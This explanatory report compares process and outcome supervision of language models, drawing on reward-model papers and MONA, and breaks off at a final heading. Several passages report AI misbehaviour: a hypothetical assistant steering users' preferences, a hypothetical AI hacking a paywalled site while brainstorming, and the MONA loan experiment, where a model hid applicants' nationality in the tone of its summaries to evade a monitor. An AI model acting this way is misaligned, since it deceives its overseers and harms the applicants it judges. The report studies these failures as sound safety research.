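# Why the line between process and outcome depends on how the task is described

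## Steps, answers and the labels put on them

Process supervision and outcome supervision are two ways of giving feedback to an AI system that works through a problem in writing. Outcome supervision bases feedback only on the result, while process supervision gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. The terms come mainly from research on language models (systems that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time), especially on mathematics, where a model usually writes several lines of working before it gives an answer. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the choice as one between rewarding each correct step and rewarding only the correct final answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023)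 report experiments comparing the two, and much of the vocabulary below comes from these papers.

The choice matters for AI safety as well as for better mathematics. A system rewarded only for results can get that reward by means that nobody would have approved. Uesato and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that is trained on its users' reported satisfaction and might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Feedback on each action would not reward it for doing so.

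### One question, two solutions

The claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n can show how the labels work. The sum is 12 when n = 3 and 20 when n = 4. Proving the claim is a common exercise for students learning to write proofs, and *Using Cases in a Proof*, part of an open textbook, states it as a proposition about all integers.

Suppose someone puts the claim to a language model as a yes-or-no question: is n² + n even for every whole number n? The model might write either of these two solutions.

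| Step | Sound solution | Flawed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n² + n = n(n + 1). | Take any whole number n. |
| 2 | n and n + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even. | n² is even and n is even. |
| 3 | A product with an even factor is even, so n² + n is even. | The sum of two even numbers is even, so n² + n is even. |
| 4 | Yes. | Yes. |

Each column is a *transcript*, which is everything the system wrote, in order, up to and including its result. Each row in a column is a *step*, a part of the transcript that gets its own label. The last line, "Yes", is the *declared output*, the part that the task description specifies as the result to be judged.

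The flawed solution goes wrong at step 2, where the writer treats half of the cases as though they were all of them. If n is 3, for example, then n² is 9, and neither number is even. To fix this, the writer only needs to add that when n is odd, n² is odd too, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. The final answer is correct despite the error.

An *outcome label* is a single verdict on the whole declared output. Here a few lines of code can issue it by comparing "Yes" with a stored answer, and both transcripts pass. A *step label* is a verdict on whether a single step is valid given the steps before it. All four steps of the sound solution pass. In the flawed solution, only step 2 fails. Step 3 passes because the sum of two even numbers is even. The *first error* is the earliest invalid step in a transcript. A *false positive* is a transcript, like the flawed one, that passes the check on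 its declared output despite containing an invalid step. The *checker* is whatever issues the verdict. It can be a person, another model, a suite of tests, or a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows its rules.

Process and outcome therefore differ on this question, because the two solutions have the same outcome label but different step labels.

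Random guessing would get half of yes-or-no questions right. For this reason, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a work on mathematical benchmarks, describes rewriting such questions to make their answers less guessable. A numerical answer is harder to guess, but a model can still reach it through faulty reasoning. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts these false positives by how the error escapes notice. In one of its examples, the model computes x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question happens to ask for the absolute value of x. In another, the model divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and x turns out to be 2.

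### Choices inside a step label

Nothing in a transcript determines where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to start a new line for each step, which made the steps easy to separate. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that places the boundaries according to how confident the model is as it writes. The choice affects what a label can convey. If steps 2 and 3 of the flawed solution are merged ("n² and n are both even, so their sum is even"), the whole step is marked wrong, and its label no longer separates the false premise from the valid inference that follows it.

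Researchers also differ over how to label the steps after the first error. Uesato and colleagues asked their annotators to find the first major mistake, then marked every step before it correct and every step from there on incorrect. On the flawed solution, that rule would give one pass and three fails. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first incorrect step, so the same solution would get a pass, a fail and no further labels. Judging each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold would give a fail at step 2 and passes for the rest. All three methods place the first error at step 2, but only the last judges the later steps separately.

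A valid step can also lead nowhere. For example, "n² + n = n + n²" is true but gets the writer no closer to an answer. Lightman and colleagues instructed their labellers to mark a step as positive only if it was correct, reasonable and made progress towards the solution. A step that was correct and reasonable but made no progress could be neutral. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, cautions that labels of this kind track whether a step is correct and not necessarily whether the model is on the right path. A step can be valid without making progress, or make progress without being valid, and a step label in the sense defined above concerns only validity.

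### What people do with the labels

Stored answers and human graders are available for training problems but mostly unavailable for new ones. Labels are therefore most often used to train a *reward model*, which learns to predict them so that developers can score or select another model's work. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) established this approach with outcome labels in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution correct or incorrect solely by its final answer, and trained a second model, called a verifier, to predict the mark. They noted that some solutions would reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and still be marked correct.

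The arithmetic of that training shows where the two kinds of label pull apart. Write y for the label, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and p for the probability of a pass that the reward model assigns. A standard penalty, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

In the version of an outcome reward model that Lambert treats as canonical, the model makes a prediction at every token, and y is always the verdict on the final answer. A process reward model makes a prediction at the end of each step, and y is that step's label. Suppose a reward model assigns p = 0.9 at the end of "n² is even and n is even". With outcome labels, y is 1 because the transcript ends in the right word, so the penalty is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms) and training pushes p up slightly. With step labels, y is 0 because the sentence is false, so the penalty is about 2.30 and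 training pushes p down strongly.

A developer can then use a reward model to choose among sampled solutions. In a procedure known as best-of-N, a model writes many solutions to one problem, the reward model scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Each solution needs a single score. For an outcome reward model, Lightman and colleagues used the prediction at the last token. For a process reward model, they multiplied the probabilities of the individual steps to estimate the chance that every step is correct. Suppose the step probabilities are 0.97, 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 for the sound solution, and 0.98, 0.05, 0.95 and 0.97 for the flawed one. The products are about 0.90 and 0.05, and the second is low because of one bad step. An outcome reward model that had learned its labels perfectly would score both solutions at 1, so the choice between them would be left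 to chance.

The remaining use is as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from a reward model, but it doesn't have to. In Lambert's example, a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77, however the model got there. The same scheme would give a reward of 1 to both solutions to the yes-or-no question about n² + n, and so reinforce both ways of arguing.

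Step labels can enter reinforcement learning too, though usually indirectly, through a reward model trained on them. In one procedure, Uesato and colleagues had the model generate 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one the process reward model scored highest, and repeated this until the model reached a final answer. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions. Zheng and colleagues describe this kind of training as a loop, since a better model produces new transcripts, and labels on those transcripts can train the next reward model.

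### The same claim as a proof and as a program

So far the declared output has been one word, with the reasoning outside it. Change the request to "Prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n", and a model could hand in the first three lines of either column without altering a character. Those lines were the working a moment ago. Now they are the declared output. (The model may have tried n = 1, 2 and 3 on the way, and such scratch work belongs to the transcript without belonging to the proof.)

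*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) says that rewards for final answers are inapplicable to theorem proving, because the task is to produce a rigorous derivation, which may not end in a number. In that work, mathematicians gave each proof an overall score of 0, 0.5 or 1. By the definition above, this is an outcome label, since it is one verdict on the declared output as a whole. Yet the full score was for proofs in which every logical step was clearly justified, so a grader could hardly award it without going through the steps. One of the grading prompts in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) makes this explicit by instructing a model to check each step against the steps before it and to return "correct" only if it reaches the end and every step is valid. The resulting verdict can reasonably be called a judgement of both the outcome and the process.

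The line between asking a question and asking for a proof is not especially firm either. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems written for the proof assistant Lean, has a format for "Is it true that…?" problems in which the entry states the proposition. A system that can only write proofs can then settle the question by proving either the proposition or its negation. The mathematics is the same as in a plain yes-or-no question, but the system submits a proof instead of a yes or no.

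The claim also has a life as a program. Ask for one that takes a whole number n and returns (n² + n)/2. Because n² + n is always even, the value is always a whole number; it is also the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. That request, stated precisely enough, is the *specification*, the statement of what a program must do (or, for a proof, of what it must prove). In the programming language Python, where `//` divides and drops any remainder, a correct program needs one line of work:

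`return n * (n + 1) // 2`

The flawed argument has a counterpart in code as well. A programmer who believed that n² and n were both even might halve them separately:

`return n * n // 2 + n // 2`

For n = 4 this gives 8 + 2 = 10, which is right. For n = 3 it gives 4 + 1 = 5, but the correct value is 6. The result is one too low for every odd n. The usual way to check a program is with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with known values. Lambert illustrates the method with a different function, tested at 0, 1 and 10. The flawed program above would pass tests at 0, 2 and 10 but fail a test at 3.

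A program is harder to classify because either the code or the numbers it returns could count as the result. The task asks for the code, which, like a proof, has parts that a reader can inspect one by one. But the tests check only the numbers, much as the answer-checker checked only the word "Yes".

The vocabulary was somewhat loose from the beginning. Uesato and colleagues used "answer" for the full reasoning trace and "final answer" for its last step, so even in grade-school arithmetic the "answer" included the process. Lightman and colleagues remarked that without an easy-to-check final answer, deciding whether a solution is correct amounts to finding its first mistake. If so, the grader of a proof must do process supervision to assign an outcome label, and it is less clear what separate step labels would add.

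A new task description can turn what was previously part of the working into the result. Researchers have defined process and outcome in several competing ways, and the definitions do not all treat such a case alike. One question is when labels on the steps of a proof or a program provide information that a label on the whole does not. Another is which parts of the distinction between process and outcome still hold when the task description changes.

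## Four definitions of the line between process and outcome

Researchers draw the line between process and outcome in at least four places. Some distinguish the two by whether the checker grades the reasoning or the final answer, and others by whether it gives a value to each step or a single value to the whole transcript. The terms can also describe how developers build a system, either from subtasks that people understand or by tuning the whole system for its results. In some writing on AI safety, the distinction depends on whether the training signal is based on the observed effects of a system's actions in the world.

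### What the checker grades, and how finely

Uesato and colleagues drew the line by whether supervision covers only the final result or every step of the reasoning. They counted training with step labels as process-based. They also counted training a model to imitate complete human-written solutions, because the model learns from the working as well as the answer.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, a theoretical work on reinforcement learning, defined the difference by the "temporal resolution" of the reward. They treat a transcript as a series of states and actions. For a written solution, the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next step. Under process supervision, the learner sees a reward r after each of the H actions:

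(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

Under outcome supervision, the learner sees only the total:

(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R), where R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H

Suppose a valid step earns 0.25 and an invalid one earns nothing. The flawed four-step solution about n² + n, which took n² and n to be even for every n, would earn 0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.25. From the total of 0.75, a learner could work out that one step failed but not which one. (Jia and colleagues prove that, if the data cover enough cases, the missing detail need not make learning much harder statistically.)

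That total is still a grade on the reasoning. For language models, Jia and colleagues explicitly count a single reward for the overall quality of the written reasoning as outcome supervision. Under Uesato and colleagues' definition, such a reward looks more like process supervision.

The two definitions give different results in an experiment by Lightman and colleagues. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, with labels from three sources: a check of the final answer, a larger reward model's single verdict on each solution, and that model's labels on the individual steps. The larger model had learned to judge steps. The flawed solution about n² + n would pass the answer check. If the larger model judged it correctly, it would fail the solution as a whole, and in its step labels it would pass the first step and fail the second.

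Lightman and colleagues called both single-verdict versions outcome supervision. They granted that checking the final answer was "more explicitly outcome based", but considered the step-reading model's verdict the more relevant comparison, and invited readers to decide for themselves. Reward models trained on step labels were the best at picking correct solutions out of 500 candidates. Those trained on the step-reading model's single verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on answer checks. So on these problems, grading the reasoning helped, and grading it step by step helped further.

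The more recent *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both terms in its title. It trains a model to judge whether a solution is correct. The model first writes out its reasoning about the steps, then predicts the verdict, and its reward depends only on whether the prediction is right. Its step-checking improves anyway, because accurate judgements about steps tend to lead to accurate verdicts. The title uses "outcome-only" for the reward and "process supervision" for an ability the model picks up.

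### How developers build the system

*Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) describes a spectrum of whole systems, from process-based to outcome-based. It came from Ought, which was developing an AI research assistant. At the process-based end, developers break a task into subtasks that people understand, and they supervise each subtask directly. At the outcome-based end, they optimise the system end to end, adjusting every part according to how good the final results are.

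Question answering can be supervised by outcome, by process, or by a mix of the two. A developer could train one neural network to map questions straight to answers. Alternatively, the developer could train separate networks to turn the question into web searches, extract relevant text from the results, and summarize a long answer, using human demonstrations or feedback for each network's own job. In the mixed case, the developer keeps the separate networks but lets the searching network learn whatever queries lead to highly rated answers.

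Having separate parts isn't enough to make a system process-based. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a system that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three networks looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all three together to predict rewards and choose good moves, so that network doesn't have to represent the game in a way a person could interpret. They contrast this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers hadn't watched many similar telescopes succeed, but they expected this one to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan.

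On this definition, training on step labels doesn't necessarily make a language model process-based. The model may write steps that people can follow, but nobody has divided the computation behind each step into parts with known roles. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent, since training sets their internal weights by how well the whole network performs. They also expect constant pressure to make systems more outcome-based, because a developer who starts with a sensible decomposition can nearly always improve some overall measure by tuning all the parts to it. The parts then gradually lose their separate meanings.

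### Whether the reward waits for consequences

In *All of HoldenKarnofsky's Comments + Replies*, a page of forum comments, Holden Karnofsky describes a version of the distinction aimed at the risks of advanced AI. As an AI works through a task, an auditor occasionally picks one of its steps at random. The AI generates a few alternatives to that step, and the auditor rates them by how good they seem, without knowing how they would turn out. Training uses only those ratings. Karnofsky contrasts rewarding an AI because it achieved X with rewarding it because Y seems a well-reasoned step towards X. He says the number of steps between audits also matters, but is "a different distinction".

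Steven Byrnes reconstructed this view in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* after an exchange with Karnofsky. In one of his examples, an AI does five hours of brainstorming that no human can see, then proposes sending an email. This still counts as process-based as long as the AI had no internet access or human contact while brainstorming. The auditor judges the email before anyone sends it, and training then adjusts only what the AI did since its previous proposal. Byrnes's rule is never to pass a training signal back through a sequence in which the AI acts in the world and the consequences play out.

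The supervisors see a list of proposed steps, each the outcome of thinking that they can't inspect, although the name "process-based" might suggest that they see how the AI reaches its conclusions. Byrnes called the term "almost a shell game" and complained that it ran together a plan, which is a training procedure, and a hope that the printed steps describe everything important that is going on. In the exchange itself, Byrnes remarked that if an AI spent ten years producing a plan, it would be natural to call the ten years "process" and the plan "outcome".

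The two also disagreed about whether the AI needs to be isolated while it thinks. Byrnes imagined an AI with unrestricted internet access, asked to design a cheaper lidar unit (a laser sensor for cars). It breaks into a website, reads a paywalled textbook and then proposes an excellent first step. The auditor sees only the proposal and rates it highly, so training rewards the break-in. Karnofsky replied that the auditors could keep the AI away from browsers and other tools while it generated the alternatives for an audit, and leave it unrestricted at other times. Byrnes's later account still treats isolation during the thinking as essential.

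Byrnes agreed that this blocks one way an AI could become dangerous, in which it stumbles on a slightly manipulative action, does better because of it, and is reinforced until the behaviour grows. It does much less about an AI that picks up bad aims in some other way and acts on them without warning. Byrnes also thought it would make AI much less useful. For example, an AI designing an aeroplane might propose asking the bolt supplier what temperature was used to temper the steel. This may be a great idea, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't distinguish it from the many other proposals that sound just as reasonable. Karnofsky was more hopeful, and Byrnes acknowledged that the pessimism depended on particular expectations about how future AI will work.

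### MONA and the direction of rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned essentially the same idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that maximises the immediate reward plus the rewards expected later:

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σ γ^(j−i) r(s_j, a_j) ], summing over every later step j

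Here E is an average over what might happen, and γ is a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA removes the sum and has the overseer supply the foresight:

r_I(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r_A(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but training encourages only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

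Suppose an agent can begin a two-step task in two ways. The overseer rates the straightforward opening 0.9 and an odd-looking one 0.6. The straightforward opening leads to a reward of 0.5 at the second step, while the odd one sets up a trick that earns 1. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning compares totals of 1.4 and 1.6 and reinforces the trick. With the same ratings, MONA compares only 0.9 and 0.6 and reinforces the straightforward opening.

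Rohin Shah, the senior author of the work, has commented that the kind of feedback is partly independent of whether rewards are passed backwards in time. A developer can use process-based feedback and still let later rewards shape earlier actions. Uesato and colleagues' reinforcement learning method that picked the best of 96 candidate steps happened to avoid this because it treated each step as a separate episode.

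Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of backward propagation with a simulated loan office. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read an application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

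With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities than for others. It avoided the monitor's penalties and scored higher than it could have without using nationality. With exactly the same rewards under MONA, it scored about as well as was possible without nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality no longer affected its decisions. The monitor's feedback on the first step hadn't been enough to prevent the trick while the reward for the final decision could flow back to that step. (The monitor may have contributed little. When the researchers accidentally reversed its reward, the results stayed much the same.)

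MONA also requires that approval not depend on observing what the action led to, which excludes a popular way of producing step labels. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes a version in which a model continues a solution eight times from each intermediate step, and the step's label depends on how those continuations end. If six of the eight reached the right answer, the step might get 0.75. The false claim that n² and n are always even would probably score close to 1, since almost any continuation would end in "Yes".

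Other methods mix the sources. For mathematics, *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds a discounted reward for the final result to each step's own label. For AI agents, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so researchers have to estimate this from the eventual outcome. All of these labels count as process supervision if the definition depends on how finely the checker grades, but under MONA's rule, labels that depend on the final result do not qualify as approval.

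Farquhar and colleagues used the loan task again to test whether the restriction mattered. They kept the short-sighted training but based the approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading it. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, this time to influence the frozen model's decision. Keeping later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps therefore didn't prevent this behavior when the approval itself depended on the outcome.

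The restriction is a matter of degree. An overseer can predict how useful an action will be without seeing what follows, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this approach to suit most cases. Delegating the prediction to a prediction market would allow cleverer strategies, but traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high reward without mentioning the problem. The overseer could loosen the restriction further by letting the AI finish the task in a simulator and approving actions based on the results. If the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and calculates approval from the final reward, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

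MONA doesn't remove every incentive to cheat. An agent can still gain from impressing the overseer with its current action or from a trick that fits inside one step. MONA may also reduce performance, because training won't encourage excellent strategies that the overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time.

### One training run, four verdicts

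One example is a training run in which developers give a language model a formal statement of the claim that n² + n is always even. The model writes out its thinking, with no length limit, and then submits one proof, which the proof assistant Lean checks. The reward is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Training reinforces everything the model wrote in a rewarded attempt, including the thinking before the proof.

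| Basis of the definition | Verdict on this run | A change that would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker grades | Process | Ask only for a yes or no and compare it with a stored answer |
| How finely it grades | Outcome | Give each step of the proof its own reward |
| How developers build the system | Outcome | Train separate components to propose and prove intermediate claims, with feedback on each job |
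| Whether the reward waits for consequences | Process | Base the reward on what happens after people use the proof |

The run is process-based if we classify it by what the checker grades, because a pass depends on every inference in the proof. That label applies only to the proof, and the thinking before it isn't graded separately. The proof is also the declared output, so a reader who takes "final result" to mean whatever the model submits could call the run outcome-based.

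The training signal from Lean is easier to classify by its level of detail, because each attempt produces a single number. A proof that fails at its second line gets the same 0 as one that fails at its fortieth, so the run is outcome-based by this criterion.

Training a model on Lean's pass or fail result is also outcome-based by construction. Nobody has divided the work into subtasks or trained a component for each one, and the result is used to adjust the whole network. If some strange way of thinking gets more proofs accepted, training will reinforce it whether or not a person could follow it. People understand Lean's rules, but training changes the model, not Lean.

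The reward can be given before the proof has any consequences in the world, because Lean checks only the proof's text. This closely resembles Byrnes's example in which an AI brainstorms for five hours, unseen and in isolation, and then gets a verdict on its product before anyone uses it. MONA wouldn't change how rewards are passed back here, since a run with one submission has no later rewards.

The last verdict is less certain if the model can send Lean a partial proof, read the error message and try again. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending whenever the model receives a reward or a response that could affect what it does next, so each error message ends a step. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the reward for the final proof back to every earlier attempt, which isn't allowed under MONA. Under Byrnes's definition, the run could still count as process-based as long as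 Lean and the model were both inside the isolated environment.

### Which definition matters for which purpose

The differences that matter for accuracy are what the checker grades and how finely, though neither guarantees an improvement. On grade-school problems, Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate human solutions got 22.3% of final answers wrong, similar to the 23.5% for one trained only on whether its answers were right. In general, they advised using outcome-based feedback where success can be measured reliably and completely. For instance, a computer chip's layout can be optimised for area and power consumption, while supervising each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge.

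The same two models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with correct final answers, annotators found a mistake in 11.4% of those from the imitating model and 19.8% of those from the other. The gap is uncertain because annotators often disagreed. The estimates ranged from 4.8% to 18.0% for the imitating model and from 7.9% to 31.7% for the other, depending on whether both annotators or only one had to report the mistake. Still, someone who wants reasoning that a student or a scientist can rely on has good reason to grade the reasoning itself. Ought's definition also concerns legibility, and it covers parts of a system that never appear in its written steps. Karnofsky's definition does little for legibility, since it permits any amount of unseen thinking.

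Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as "inherently safer" because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The loan experiment suggests that this depends on whether a final reward shapes the same actions as the step rewards. If it does, training favours a process that looks good and also produces a high final score, by whatever hidden means. For avoiding incentives to manipulate the world, the most important question is therefore whether consequences can feed back into training. This question hardly arises for a model that submits one proof to Lean, but it would arise constantly for the business adviser that Stuhlmüller and Byun imagine. That adviser could learn about trades and hiring either from the returns that followed or from a supervisor's judgement of each decision beforehand.

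## What happens to a label when the declared output changes

Whether a verdict on the flawed argument about n² + n counts as an outcome label depends on what the task asked for. With a little notation, we can state this exactly and see what stays the same when the task description changes.

### A test for outcome labels

Take one task and all the transcripts that a model might write for it. Let o be the rule that picks out the declared output, so that o(t) is the declared output of transcript t. A label ℓ is an outcome label relative to o if any two transcripts with the same declared output always receive the same label:

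if o(t) = o(t′), then ℓ(t) = ℓ(t′)

Put another way, the declared output alone settles the label.

For the yes-or-no question, o returns only the last line, which is "Yes" for both the sound and the flawed solution. The comparison with a stored answer passes both, as it would any transcript that ends in "Yes", so it is an outcome label relative to the answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* gives another such transcript, in which a model computes n² + n for n = 1, 2 and 3, gets an even number each time, and concludes that the claim is true for every n.

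By contrast, the verdict "every step is valid" is true of the sound solution and false of the flawed one, although both end in "Yes". One such pair is enough to show that the verdict is not an outcome label relative to the answer.

Now let o return the whole solution. The two solutions are then different outputs, so they can have different labels. Transcripts with the same solution, word for word, always get the same verdict on whether every step is valid. That verdict is therefore now an outcome label, even though the checker works exactly as before.

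| Label | Sound solution | Flawed solution | Does the answer settle it? | Does the whole solution settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Every step is valid | Pass | Fail | No | Yes |
| Step 2 is valid | Pass | Fail | No | Yes |

Enlarging the declared output can add outcome labels but cannot remove any. The whole solution includes the answer, so any label that can be determined from the answer can also be determined from the solution.

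The test assumes a checker that always gives the same text the same verdict, which human annotators don't quite do. The test also covers only labels on what the system wrote. It excludes any label that depends on events after the transcript ends, such as whether a business plan made money, because two identical plans could fare differently. This is slightly odd, since Karnofsky and Byrnes would regard such a label as the clearest case of outcome-based feedback.

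### Steps as small tasks

Conversely, a step label becomes an outcome label if we cut the transcript just before the step, treat everything up to the cut as the question, and treat the step as the answer. For the flawed solution, the second small task would be "Is n² + n even for every whole number n? The solution so far reads 'Take any whole number n.' Write the next line." The model's output is "n² is even and n is even", and the checker fails it. This verdict is a step label for the original task and an outcome label for the small one.

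Doing this for every line gives four small tasks, with the verdicts pass, fail, pass and pass. Each task has to include the earlier lines. The third line of the flawed solution relies on n² and n being even, so a checker who saw it alone couldn't tell whether it followed.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used the same technique to test whether an outcome reward model, built to give one score to a complete solution, could locate mistakes. They split each solution of N steps into N separate instances and had the model score each one.

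In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, an agent makes a series of changes to the same codebase. After change k, a separate set of tests runs on a copy of the agent's work and gives r_k = 1 if every check passes and r_k = 0 otherwise. The agent solves the task only if every r_k is 1. Each r_k is an outcome label if the declared output is that one change, and a step label if the declared output is the whole project. Most of the test sets also recheck behaviour from earlier changes, so an agent can fail change 5 by breaking something it built in change 2.

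A change of notation alone can also turn outcome labels into process labels. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a roadmap for reproducing OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, describes an outcome reward as a process reward whose intermediate values are all zero. The sound solution and the flawed one would then both receive 0, 0, 0, 1, and the zeros don't indicate whether a step is valid.

Conventions of this kind can conflict. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, treat the outcome label as the label of the last step. They also make the common assumption that every step after a wrong step is wrong. In the flawed solution about n² + n, the last step is correct under the first convention because "Yes" is right, but incorrect under the second because step 2 is wrong. They found that 15.3% of the solutions in ProcessBench, a benchmark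 with human labels on mathematical steps, had a wrong step but a right answer.

### Whether "outcome" still means anything

An obvious objection is that this makes the word "outcome" empty, because anyone could turn process into outcome by declaring more of the text to be output. If o returns the whole transcript, any two transcripts with the same declared output are identical, so every label from a consistent checker passes the test. That includes a label on step 2 alone, which is clearly a step label.

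The objection is correct about the formal test. Calling something an outcome label is incomplete without specifying the declared output, o. In practice, though, nobody can choose o freely.

The declared output should match what the user needs and what the system delivers. A programmer who only wants to know whether (n² + n)/2 is always a whole number needs a "Yes", while a student learning to write proofs needs the argument. Uesato and colleagues mention question-answering systems whose users can hardly rely on a correct answer without seeing its sources, so for those users the sources belong in the output. If a system discards its working before replying, the working shouldn't be called output, because the user never received it.

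Declaring the proof to be the output changes what a label measures only if the checker can evaluate proofs. A script that compares "Yes" with a stored answer can't do that. If a teacher asks for proofs but grades them with that script, the labels still measure only whether the final answer is correct.

A further answer to the objection is that one verdict differs from a list of verdicts, even when both depend on the same text. The flawed solution could receive "fail" or "pass, fail, pass, pass". A reader can work out "fail" from the list, but can't recover the list from "fail" alone. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes an explicit rule for reducing the list to one verdict, in a prompt that instructs a model to return "true" only if it has confirmed every step and found no new inconsistencies. This is why this report has defined an outcome label from the start as a single verdict on the declared output.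 Changing o changes what the verdict is about, but an outcome label must still be a single verdict.

The items on the list can be requirements for the response instead of steps of reasoning. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) compares a verifier that gives a response one yes-or-no verdict with one that judges each requirement in a checklist. A response that meets two of three requirements gets 2/3 from the checklist verifier and could get zero from the other.

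The list can also have gaps. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a form of supervision between outcome and process, in which the learner gets a label every k steps. With k = 2, a four-step solution would have labels on steps 2 and 4. (How much information the location of an error carries is a separate calculation.)

A checker chooses how much of the transcript to judge and how many verdicts to give. A one-word answer has no parts to judge separately, which leaves three combinations: one verdict on the answer, one verdict on the whole solution, or a verdict on each step.

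### One set of solutions, three kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues compared these combinations in a 2023 experiment. They needed far more step labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a large reward model as the labeller. They had built it from GPT-4 and trained it on about 800,000 human step labels. The models that learned from its labels were much smaller, and their initial training used roughly 200 times less computation.

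For each problem, the researchers sampled between 1 and 200 solutions from a small model. They then trained one series of reward models on each kind of label, using the same solutions for each series. The large model labeled a whole solution "correct" only if every step passed, and it stopped labeling steps at the first failure.

A step failed if the large model gave it more than a 20% chance of being bad. Lightman and colleagues called this threshold arbitrary but set it low because the model was slightly biased towards approving steps.

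Suppose the large model put the chance of a bad step at 0.03, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.02 for the four lines of the flawed solution. Only line 2 would cross the threshold, which would make the single verdict "incorrect" and end the step labels at line 2.

Step labels did best, followed by single verdicts and then answer checks. Step labels led at every amount of training data. The results are curves averaged over three training runs, and they show the order more clearly than the exact size of either gap.

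Moving from the answer check to the single verdict changes the output from the answer to the whole solution, but each solution still gets one verdict. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gain to false positives, which pass the answer check but which the large model can catch. However, the move also replaces an exact checker with a fallible one. In one of their examples, the large model marked as correct a probability calculation that had missed half of the favourable cases. The answer check would have rejected it. The gain is therefore net of the large model's own mistakes.

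Moving from the single verdict to step labels is a cleaner comparison because the solutions, the labeller and the threshold all stay the same. The single verdict is just a summary of the step judgements, so the step labels add only the location of the first error. However, outcome and process models also use different rules to score a whole solution, so some of the gain could come from the scoring, though probably not most of it.

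The test scored all three series only on final answers, so picking the flawed solution about n² + n would have counted as a success. The models trained on answer checks came last, even though their training used the same criterion as the test. Because the test didn't check the steps, the experiment can't show how often the chosen solutions had valid reasoning, which is what someone asking for a proof would want to know.

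The gain from changing the output probably also depends on the problems. Lightman and colleagues thought that MATH, their dataset of competition problems, arguably overemphasised false positives, where bad reasoning leads to a right answer. On problems where this never happened, the answer check and the single verdict would agree except where the large model erred, so the only gain left would come from locating the error.

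Their full-size models give a rough idea of the size of the difference, though the comparison is less controlled. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the model trained on step labels picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answer checks and 61.3% for a majority vote. But the answer-trained model learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled uniformly, while most of the step-labelled solutions were selected because they were convincing but wrong. The nine-point difference between the two models therefore combines the effects of the output, the location of errors and the training data.

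### Answer errors and reasoning errors

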